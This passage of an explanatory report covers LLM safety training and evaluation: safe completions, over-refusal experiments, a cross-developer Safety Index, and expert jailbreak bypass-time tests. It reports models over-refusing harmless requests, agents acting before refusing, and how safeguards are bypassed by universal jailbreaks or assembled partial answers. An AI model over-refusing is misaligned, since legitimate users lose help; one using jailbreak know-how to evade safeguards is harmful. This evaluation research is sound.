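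|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Small gain | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | Up 9 points | Higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Up by more than 1.0 | Up 10 points | Much higher |

The dual-use row matters most because refusal training handles these requests badly. Safe-completion training improved both safety and helpfulness on them, even in the controlled experiment, which is a better result than the trade-off in the Llama experiments.

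Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, but this gain is less impressive than it looks. The grader gives a bare refusal 1, a refusal with some safety education 2, and concrete alternatives 3, so a model can gain a whole point by adding a few sentences of advice to its refusals. That advice may be useful, particularly because the grader tended to label some dual-use requests as malicious, so some of these users were probably legitimate. But a higher score doesn't mean that users got more of what they wanted, whether their intentions were good or bad.

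In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion version gave unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity slightly more often than the refusal version did. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor. Minor failures would fit a reward that tolerates small violations, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

In both comparisons, safe-completion training made unsafe answers less severe overall, shifting them from moderate or high harm towards low or negligible harm. A second grader, which did not see OpenAI's policy, rated each unsafe answer's harm by how bad the outcome could be and how likely it was. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were rated moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled experiment on the same prompts, the two versions were equally safe, but the safe-completion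 version scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

Those percentages cover only unsafe answers, so they have to be combined with how often each model gives one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports failure rates on a different set of prompts, written by biologists trying to extract forbidden information. On these prompts, o3 gave unsafe answers 17.1% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 7.9%. If the severity percentages also held here, o3 would give about 73 answers of moderate or high harm per 1,000 and GPT-5 Thinking about 12. The estimate is rough, but it shows that counting failures alone can understate an improvement.

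The graders were OpenAI's own models, so human review was a useful check. Three to five people compared the answers to each of 2,000 prompts on illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Production: o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Production: GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

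The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Safety improved by only three points in the controlled experiment, though the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. Helpfulness improved more, which suggests that the graders measured a difference users would notice.

These prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use, where few people try hard to get around a safeguard. OpenAI also had 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing try to plan violent attacks with GPT-5 Thinking and o3, without knowing which was which. The testers judged GPT-5 Thinking safer 65% of the time, which OpenAI attributes to safe-completion training and to how much detail the answers gave. In a similar test on biological weapons, the figure was 60%. When specialists tried to extract the most complete answers possible on ten bioweapons topics, the two models did about equally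 well, with o3 often revealing slightly more. The advantage of safe completions seems to shrink when a skilled person is trying to defeat them.

Results also vary by subject. GPT-5's faster version, which answers without long reasoning, did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests about illegal activity, and OpenAI credits safe completions for this. But it did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's reviewers judged the exploitative answers low in severity.

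### Reasons without refusals

Safe-completion training changes the reward, but a developer who has only example answers can still change their content. Kim and Kim, who found that training Llama models on more bare refusals made them more over-cautious, also studied what the answers contain. They divided a typical safety answer into a refusal statement and a rationale. The refusal statement is a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". The rationale explains what is wrong with the request, for instance that counterfeiting money is illegal and carries severe penalties.

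They took 256 harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data and prepared several versions of the answers, keeping the wording as similar as possible. They then trained base models on one version at a time, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The harmful requests in the table come from MaliciousInstruct, a set of plainly harmful prompts, and the harmless ones come from XSTest.

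| Content of the safety answers | Llama: complies with harmful | Llama: answers harmless | Mistral: complies with harmful | Mistral: answers harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement only | 2% | 48% | 1% | 56% |
| Statement, then rationale | 2% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| Rationale only | 6% | 71% | 6% | 75% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 5% | 80% | 8% | 83% |

Removing the stock phrase from the beginning of the answer raised the share of harmless questions the Llama model answered from 39% to 71%. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on statements and rationales responded that it couldn't help with anything that might cause harm, while the model trained on rationales alone explained how to do it.

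This also led to a few more harmful answers, at least on this test. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama's compliance stayed at 2% and Mistral's rose from 1% to 4%. On four tests with harder prompts, many of them jailbreaks, models trained on rationales alone complied about as often as those trained on both parts (20% and 21% for Llama, 15% and 16% for Mistral). Models trained on the statement alone complied more often, at 25% for Llama and 27% for Mistral. So the rationale seems to provide most of the protection against harder requests, and the statement causes most of the over-refusal.

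Kim and Kim's explanation is that a prompt carries two signals, its meaning and its surface wording. If hundreds of training answers begin with the same phrase, the model can learn to respond to alarming words like "kill" or "shoot" with that phrase, regardless of what the prompt means. To write a rationale, the model has to explain what is wrong with the particular request, which is hard to do without using its meaning.

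Several of their experiments support this. They removed words from harmless XSTest prompts to see which most affected how the Llama model began its answer. With rationale-only training, the influential words were relevant to the meaning in 78 of 79 prompts. When training included the refusal statement, this was true of only 7, and in 48 the influential words merely sounded risky. Moving the refusal statement from the beginning of the answer to the end, where it can't determine how the answer starts, raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 39% to 60%.

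Kim and Kim's most surprising test used no refusals. They put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, and the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 71% to 44%. When they used 15 different refusal statements instead of one, the share was 55%, higher than with a single fixed statement but still well below rationales alone. Much of the damage therefore comes from using a fixed opening, regardless of its wording.

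In a final experiment, the researchers added the refusal statement only to answers about one keyword, such as "steal", and the model then answered fewer harmless questions containing that word. For "shoot", the rate fell from 88% to 72%. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the statement was attached to "kill", "steal", "shoot" or "drug" instead. With 50 questions per keyword, the difference between 36% and 42% is only three questions. The shortcut from particular words to refusal seems real, but some of the effect spreads to words the statement wasn't attached to, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the shortcut than it first appears.

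These are small models trained by imitation on a few hundred safety examples, and GPT-5 may not take the same shortcuts. But the findings are relevant to how OpenAI writes its training data. A sample about shoplifting earbuds in Yuan and colleagues' paper opens with "I can't give you advice on how to take things" and then gives reasons and an alternative. This order caused the most over-refusal in Kim and Kim's Llama model. OpenAI's models reason about the policy first, which might prevent the problem, but Kim and Kim found that the gap persisted in a control where reasoning came first.

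Developers can keep refusals and still get better explanations. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but steers it towards explanations and constructive alternatives when it does refuse.

### Harm assembled from partial answers

A safe completion leaves out the dangerous details but still contains information. Someone trying to misuse the model could ask many questions, get a harmless general answer to each, and put the pieces together. The reward can't easily prevent this because it scores one answer at a time, so each answer could get a perfect safety score even if together they amounted to a plan.

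OpenAI lists this among the remaining risks in GPT-5's system card, both for users who ask for gradually more detail and for those who combine pieces from separate sessions. It considers the risk low because novices in one of its safeguard tests did not gain significant uplift. This evidence is relevant only to novices. OpenAI also worries about experts who want to build biological weapons, and they can much better judge which pieces are missing and whether the ones they have fit together.

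Refusal training also has this problem, and in some ways it is worse. A refusal-trained model answers in full whenever a request looks innocent, as o3 did with the engineering version of the fireworks question. Someone who can break a project into innocent-looking questions would therefore get complete answers instead of general ones. Safe completions give away more only on requests that the older model would have refused, such as the question about car thieves. Which effect is larger probably depends on the subject and on whether the misuser lacks general information.

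Tests with persistent attackers provide some evidence. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks in GPT-5 Thinking for ten days, sharing what they found. In about 380 hours of work, they reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Most of the reports contained some forbidden content, but OpenAI judged only three to contain specific information of practical use for developing a weapon, and said that a classifier checking the model's answers would have blocked those. Microsoft's testers found that tailored attacks over several messages occasionally worked, but took a lot of effort and generally produced moderately harmful material. Neither result is conclusive, because OpenAI expects that causing severe harm this way would take weeks or months, and a tester looking for a single clearly harmful answer may not notice that many milder answers are harmful in combination.

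The safeguards on OpenAI's later models cover more than one answer at a time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends, though the whole conversation can. OpenAI also ran these tests with a system it calls safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations. GPT-6 Astra did significantly better than its predecessor on all of these tests. The model refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts that seem high-risk, and OpenAI now uses more context when monitoring these accounts for cyber misuse. These safeguards help only if OpenAI can connect the conversations, which is hard if the person uses several companies' models.

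The same system card uses "safe completion rate" as its main measure of safety. The name is a little misleading, because any answer that doesn't break the policy counts, including a bare refusal. OpenAI measures over-refusal separately. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 while also being more helpful on legitimate ones. Safe completions were supposed to bring this improvement, but OpenAI changed much else between these models, including its training against jailbreaks.

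For the most dangerous cybersecurity work, OpenAI restricts who can get full answers rather than relying on partial ones. The generally available version of Astra reviews code for security flaws and fixes them, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, programs that show a flaw can be attacked. Defenders use these programs too, and a general description is a poor substitute for a working exploit. OpenAI gives fuller access to a small group of testers and plans to extend it through Daybreak, its programme for defensive security work.

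## Scoring refusals: the Artificial Analysis Safety Index

OpenAI tested safe completions on its own models, with its own prompts and mostly its own graders. Other developers also test their own models, each with different prompts, so the difference between one company's model refusing 91% of harmful requests and another's refusing 95% means little. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched a Safety Index that tests many developers' models on the same five evaluations.

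Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the article that introduced the index, lists four public evaluations and one of the firm's own. Of the public evaluations, FORTRESS covers threats to national security and public safety, CyberSecEval covers help with cyberattacks, and OR-Bench mainly tests over-refusal. The fourth is Iris Safety. The firm's own evaluation, AA-Safety-Adversarial, checks whether a model still refuses when a request uses common jailbreak techniques.

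The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The first version includes offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, all taken from a wider list of risks that Artificial Analysis drew up with NVIDIA and Microsoft. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where the right answer depends heavily on context. Artificial Analysis plans to add more harms, including non-consensual sexual imagery and malicious actions by AI agents.

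This choice makes scoring easier, since few people would dispute that a model should refuse to help make a nerve agent. But it leaves out many of the requests that are hardest for models to handle correctly, so a model could do very well on the index and still mishandle the question about igniting fireworks. Hacking fits the description "no legitimate use" least well of the harms the index includes. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) point out in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that the same tool can protect a network or break into one, and that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders.

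### How many refusals is one harmful answer worth?

If a test contained only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A useful test therefore needs harmless requests too, which gives four possible outcomes, as the newsletter article *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* explains. The model can rightly refuse a harmful request, rightly answer a harmless one, wrongly refuse a harmless one or wrongly answer a harmful one, and the two mistakes have different consequences.

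The Safety Index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones. The score is a mean of the two shares that gives more weight to refusals. In its simplest form, such a mean is

score = w × (harmful requests refused) + (1 − w) × (harmless requests answered)

where w is a number between one half and 1. Here is how two invented models would score with three different weights. The weights are illustrative, and so is the use of an ordinary arithmetic mean.

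| | Refuses harmful | Answers harmless | Score if w = 1/2 | Score if w = 2/3 | Score if w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, which refuses nearly everything | 99% | 21% | 60 | 73 | 95 |
| Model B, which discriminates well | 94% | 90% | 92 | 93 | 94 |

A test of harmful requests alone would rank model A first, but the combined score ranks model B first unless w is above about 93%. Model A's 73 is still high for a model that turns away four out of five legitimate users, partly because the score is an arithmetic mean. With w at two thirds, a model that refused every request would score 67. Under a harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven results much more heavily, it would score zero.

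If w, the weight on refusals, is two thirds, one more point of refusals on harmful requests makes up for two fewer points of help on harmless ones. By that standard, the extra safety training in the University of Michigan's experiment wasn't worth it, because the 8B Llama model lost at least 2.1 points of help on harmless prompts that looked hostile for each point by which its harmful answers fell. If every answer that wasn't harmful counts as a refusal, Meta's original model scores 84.9, the Random-Mixed version 84.7 and the Hard version 70.7. The Hard version would score higher than the original only if w were above about 87%.

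The right weight for refusals depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so no experiment can determine it. Artificial Analysis prioritizes refusals because of the nature of the harms its index covers. That seems right for child safety, where a single harmful answer is very bad and people have little good reason to ask for one. For hacking, a weight that high could reward a model for refusing to help the people who fix security flaws.

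### Comparing services with bare models

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models itself, without classifiers. The aim is to simulate how a motivated attacker could use each model, and for that purpose the choice makes sense. Someone who downloads a model has no reason to install a classifier that blocks their own requests. (They could also remove its refusal training, which makes even this test generous to open-weight models.)

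But the resulting scores don't show how well the models' safety training works. Two models with exactly the same training might each refuse 80% of harmful requests. One is open-weight and is tested alone. The other sits behind a service whose classifier blocks three quarters of the harmful requests that the model would have answered. The service then stops 95% of harmful requests, and the 15-point difference is entirely due to the classifier. The classifier may also block some harmless requests, which would make the second model look more over-cautious than it is.

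Artificial Analysis distinguishes between refusals by the service and refusals by the model, but this only partly isolates the effect of the model's training. When a classifier blocks a request before the model answers, the results don't show whether the model would also have refused. The share of refusals that came from the model is therefore a minimum for what its training would have achieved alone.

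Open-weight models can give violating answers much more often than closed models. Oathout and colleagues, writing for the data company Scale AI, report that the leading open-weight model gave a violating answer to 44% of 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. Some of that gap may come from classifiers and some from training, but the percentages don't show how much each contributes.

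Comparing open-weight models only with one another avoids most of this problem. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, published such a comparison two days after the Safety Index. According to the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网, 2026), Arena searched 180,000 real conversations for requests that a model should refuse and picked 735, which concerned hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy. It then gave each request five times to each of fifteen open-weight models, which ran as agents in an isolated environment with no internet access. Other models judged whether the agents had helped.

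On average, the models complied with the request in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. That is a twelvefold difference between models that anyone can download, so an open-weight model won't necessarily comply, at least in the form its developer released.

In Arena's figures, the share of requests that a model went along with at least once rose over five tries to 28.8% on average, and to 68.3% for M3.1 Flash. If M3.1 Flash's tries had been independent, its figure would have been 1 − 0.558⁵, or about 95%. Models evidently tend to refuse the same requests each time, so a single-try score understates what a persistent user can get, but by less than it would if tries were independent.

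A service can also change after the test. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, regularly gives models a set of 542 biology prompts and scores both their refusals of hazardous requests and their answers to harmless ones. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) shows that scores were mostly stable between early October and early November 2026. For one Anthropic model, though, the score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% within days, which could have made a ranking that included the model out of date.

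### Do stricter models refuse more of everything?

In the Llama experiments, training that made a model refuse more harmful requests usually made it refuse more harmless ones too. But when comparing 21 different open-weight models, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation between a model's rate of harmful answers and its rate of over-refusal (r = −0.032).

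The table shows results for five of the models on OR-Bench. The last column, added here, applies the illustrative weight of two thirds to the share of toxic prompts that a model did not answer unsafely and the share of harmless prompts that it did not refuse.

| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Gives unsafe answers to toxic prompts | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 99.6 |
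| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 96.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 96.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 80.1 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 78.6 |

The results for Llama and DeepSeek suggest a trade-off between handling toxic prompts safely and answering harmless ones, but Qwen does well on both measures, and Airavata, a model from India, does badly on both. DeepSeek and Airavata have nearly the same combined score, but DeepSeek almost never refuses a legitimate request and answers three in ten toxic prompts unsafely, while Airavata refuses two in five harmless prompts. The combined score hides this difference, so anyone choosing between them needs both numbers.

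This is consistent with the Llama experiments, which started from one model and changed its safety data. Al Hasan and Biswas instead compared models that differ in their data, their developers and how well they understand a prompt. A model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can improve on both measures at once, as Claude Opus 4.8 did over Sonnet 5. Across a mixed group of models, differences in that skill can hide a trade-off that each developer still faces.

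The near-zero correlation also doesn't fully support Al Hasan and Biswas's conclusion that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about how vulnerable it is to hostile prompts. With only 21 models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off is still possible. Several models gave almost no unsafe answers, and with so little variation, a correlation is harder to detect. The study also measures harm by whether a model's responses to toxic prompts are unsafe, so a model can count as safe without refusing. The result shows that over-refusing models aren't reliably safer, but it doesn't quite show whether models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones.

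The audit suggests that a developer's models tend to handle refusals similarly from one generation to the next. On ToxiGen, a hate speech test, three generations of small Llama models kept unsafe answers close to zero but still refused many harmless prompts (6.62% for Llama 2 and 8.61% for Llama 3.1). Qwen models consistently refused few. Al Hasan and Biswas think that the goals of post-training, the stage that includes safety training, shape this behaviour more than a model's design or size. This is plausible, but the audit covered too few generations for the differences between model families to be statistically significant.

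An average can also hide differences in how a model treats different groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate. The older Llama-3-8B refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory. Airavata gave harmful answers to 8.99% of hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group and model in the study. The Safety Index leaves measuring bias to later versions, so a model could have either problem and still score well.

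### Tests that models have outgrown

HarmBench and XSTest were standard choices two years ago. *HELM Safety* (2024), a suite of safety tests from Stanford's CRFM research centre, included HarmBench to measure how well jailbreaks work and XSTest to cover borderline requests. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones that look similar. A more recent catalogue from another Stanford group marks HarmBench as saturated, meaning so many models do well on it that it no longer separates good models from better ones.

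That verdict applies to an easier version of the test. The original *HarmBench* applies 16 attack methods to its harmful requests. The results in Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry, which cover 81 models and 400 requests, come from making each request directly. Most current models refuse direct harmful requests, and a test that uses only those can't show much more than that.

Public tests can also lose their value because developers, deliberately or not, train on them. Four of the five evaluations in the Safety Index have public origins. The security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the test items private for this reason. The tracker measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4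 Neon. This fourfold difference suggests that harder tests can still distinguish between leading models, which is an argument for the adversarial part of the Safety Index.

Adding more tests to an index helps less when the tests measure the same traits. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models with statistical methods from educational testing. Three underlying factors explained most of the differences between models: how strict they were about refusing, how truthful they were, and how they handled harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to recover a model's score. If the five evaluations in the Safety Index overlap as much as these eight benchmarks do, a model that does well on all five may have shown only that it is strict about refusing.

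Even a good set of prompts can give misleading results. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation create so much noise that fair comparisons are sometimes impossible. The source of noise that matters most for a refusal score is the judge, the program that classifies a model's answers.

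### Refused, harmless or merely useless

Some judges identify refusals only by their wording. The full version of OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts, most of them harmless but written to look suspect, plus a set of toxic ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* entry describes a small version that checks answers against a fixed list of refusal phrases and counts any answer to a toxic prompt as unsafe if it contains none of them. This test would badly underrate the safety of the models that Kim and Kim trained on rationales alone, because those models can refuse a request without using a stock phrase.

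AI judges can read an explanation, but they differ in what they count. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them. The researchers fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless material, such as school mathematics and science questions, and gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts at each stage of training. One judge assessed whether the model had complied with the request, and the other, Meta's Llama Guard 3, assessed whether the answer was harmful.

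The two measures didn't match, even for models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, whose answers were mostly coherent. This can happen when a safe completion discusses a dangerous subject in general terms, which one judge may count as compliance and the other as harmless. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that conclusions about whether fine-tuning had damaged a model's safety could change with the judge or the set of prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different model families and found that the judges largely agreed on over-refusal but differed substantially on which answers were harmful. The harmfulness half of a combined score may well be less reliable than the over-refusal half, even though it gets more weight.

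Some models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions learned the format so well that they also answered unsafe prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard judged many of these answers unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. More generally, the less coherent one Qwen model's answers became, the more of them Llama Guard labeled harmful, so it was misclassifying a lack of ability as a lack of safety.

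Artificial Analysis plots models' safety scores against their intelligence scores, and errors of this kind could make safety appear to rise with ability. The effect is probably small among leading models, which rarely write nonsense. For those models, a more serious problem is that a refusal score counts all failures equally, however much uplift the answer gives.

StrongREJECT, a test from 2024, was an early attempt to deal with this. It gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is. That is closer to what matters, but a specific, convincing answer can still be wrong, and a judge that can't test a recipe may score one that doesn't work as highly as one that does.

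An agent's refusal can be misleading. In Arena's test, models that began by using a tool complied with the harmful request in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that first responded in words. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before eventually refusing. A judge that read only the final message would have recorded a refusal. The Safety Index doesn't yet cover malicious tool use, so it can't detect these failures.

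Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring what the user asked for separately from what the model gave back, because the two together show how serious a failure is. They also recommend testing the model as an agent that writes and runs code, which is how attackers use it, and having security experts judge whether what it built is dangerous. This is slower and more expensive than having an automated judge score responses to a list of prompts. The UK AI Security Institute also relies on experts, but has them attack the safeguards and counts the hours they need to get past them.

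## Hours of expert work to bypass safeguards: the UK AI Security Institute's tests

The tests behind the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measure how long specialists need to get past a company's safeguards, because a fixed list of prompts can't show how well a model holds up against someone who keeps trying. The institute is a government body set up in 2023, and it had studied more than 30 leading AI systems by the time of the report.

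### What stops the clock

The specialists look for universal jailbreaks because one bad answer is rarely enough to do serious harm. OpenAI gives this as its reason for worrying less about a single reply that gets past one safeguard. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, and a universal jailbreak gives them access to it.

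According to the GPT-5.5 system card (April 2026), OpenAI gave the institute two versions of the model before launch, one representative of the launch version and one that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. OpenAI also supplied the malicious requests used to test the safeguards. Such requests normally come from a single category, such as biological misuse, and ask for things the company has trained its model to refuse.

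The Institute stops timing when the experts have one attack that works across the category. The answers it elicits must be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This is a much higher bar than in Meta's tests of Llama 2, where a single violating answer was enough.

The institute reports the weaknesses it finds so that the company can fix them. A published bypass time therefore applies to the version tested, which may differ from the one on sale. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the test, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

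### From ten minutes to seven hours

The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but some have become much harder to break. Its best-known comparison involves two unnamed leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Experts took ten minutes to get the first model to answer requests about biological misuse and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to do the same with the second.

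The UK government's summary describes this as a change "between model generations", which could suggest an old and a new model from the same company. The institute's own report says only that both were leading systems.

The experts broke the first model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the second. The ten minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent finding the public attack, and the 40-fold figure partly compares using a jailbreak with discovering one. The figure is still a fair description of what an attacker faces, since attackers can use a public attack without having to discover it. But it doesn't show that the second model's training was 40 times better.

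In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) calls time a "pretty rough metric". A single time for each model can depend on luck. The experts also get better at their job, so seven hours of their work in 2025 may indicate stronger safeguards than seven hours would have two years earlier. The institute warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. It expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

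In the newer GPT-5.5 test, the experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI provided, including multi-turn agentic tasks. OpenAI says that its final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from separate campaigns by outside testers. This is encouraging, but blocking jailbreaks that testers have already reported is easier than blocking new ones.

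The effort needed to bypass safeguards can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a July 2026 post from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The post reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while those on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held under the same conditions. Strong safeguards existed by then, but not every leading company was using them.

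### Why some safeguards last longer

The time needed varies almost as much within one period as it did between the two models. The first row below comes from the Trends Report and the others from Davies's talk.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
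| Latest models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

The middle row is the most informative because it holds the model constant. The model is equally capable whether someone asks it about fraud or pathogens, so general capability can't easily explain the 30-fold difference between the two. This gives a reason to doubt an idea people held when Davies started working on jailbreaks, that smarter models might understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers.

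The institute says protection varies between categories of misuse because companies put more work into some safeguards than others. It credits the progress on biology to safety training such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. A classifier built to recognise questions about pathogens won't detect requests for help with fraud. Biological misuse may also be easier to defend against because the category has fewer legitimate uses, so companies risk blocking fewer innocent users by mistake. Safeguards can also be patchy within a category, and the institute found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

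This is why reports about the same model can seem to contradict each other. A company can truthfully report that its safeguards against biological misuse did well in tests while someone else posts a screenshot of the model writing something vile.

The institute also compared capability and robustness across models, using attacks from a public competition that it ran with Gray Swan. Models that scored higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, tended to be slightly harder to attack (a correlation of about 0.31), but the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This only modestly supports the institute's explanation, because the competition measured the average success rate of attacks rather than hours of work, and GPQA is a flawed measure of capability, as Davies acknowledges. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the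 classifier monitoring it is too weak to interpret what the model is doing.

OpenAI's figures for three successive models fit this account reasonably well. On severe biological requests, with no classifier in place, GPT-5.5 scored 95.8% for safe answers and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3%. GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI improved its robustness training, scored 99.8%. Astra is also the most capable of the three, so its higher score may be due to the training, its greater capability or both. But the slight drop from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that newer models aren't automatically safer. Astra also refused slightly more harmless biology requests than GPT-5.6 Sol (2.2% compared with 1.1%).

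OpenAI reports larger gains on its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, partly because of how it built the test. It had attacker models write the prompts specifically to beat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so training against the same attacker doesn't fully explain Astra's high refusal rates.

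For GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked mostly on the system around the model. It added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for cyber abuse and extended its safeguards to more of the universal jailbreaks its automated testing had found. A company can do this only for a model it runs itself, and it can't fix weaknesses in copies people have downloaded. The institute's experts broke open-weight models about as fast as poorly defended closed ones. Letting customers fine-tune a closed model can also create weaknesses.

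### From hours to expected harm

Safeguards that take seven hours to bypass are much better than ones that take ten minutes, but that doesn't settle whether a company should release the model. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a May 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses the problem of finding thresholds for how strong safeguards have to be at a given level of risk.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to work this out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, doesn't raise expected harm above some threshold. The assistant is capable enough to be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer can't argue that it is too weak to do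 harm.

The developer first has specialists write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots how many requests each tester has succeeded with against the time spent. It grades every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Banning testers' accounts would waste a lot of their time, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and counts the time a real user would have lost as time spent.

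The next part is a model of the people who might attempt misuse. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Anyone who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm counts as making an attempt. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage if one succeeds. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the probability of success for someone who spends time t. The integral is just the average probability of success over all attempts. The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the assistant's uplift.

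Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay:

p_safeguarded(t + E) = p_unsafeguarded(t)

Here E is the extra time a person would need to get past the safeguards for all the requests they would make in time t. Someone who reaches a 5% chance of success after ten weeks with an unprotected assistant would need ten weeks plus E to reach the same chance with a safeguarded one. The safeguards reduce harm because some people give up before then.

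As an example with invented numbers, suppose people make ten attempts a year and each success would do $1 billion of damage. Half of the people give up after 4 weeks, 30% after 12 weeks and 20% after 24 weeks. Each week of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without the assistant, and 0.5 points with an unprotected assistant. Assume also that bypassing the safeguards causes the same delay however many requests a person makes, as with a universal jailbreak, and that anyone who would do better without the assistant doesn't use it.

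| Situation | Expected damage per year | Increase due to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | $104 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | $520 million | $416 million |
| Safeguards that cost one working day | $510 million | $406 million |
| Safeguards that cost 4 weeks | $340 million | $236 million |
| Safeguards that cost 12 weeks | $176 million | $72 million |

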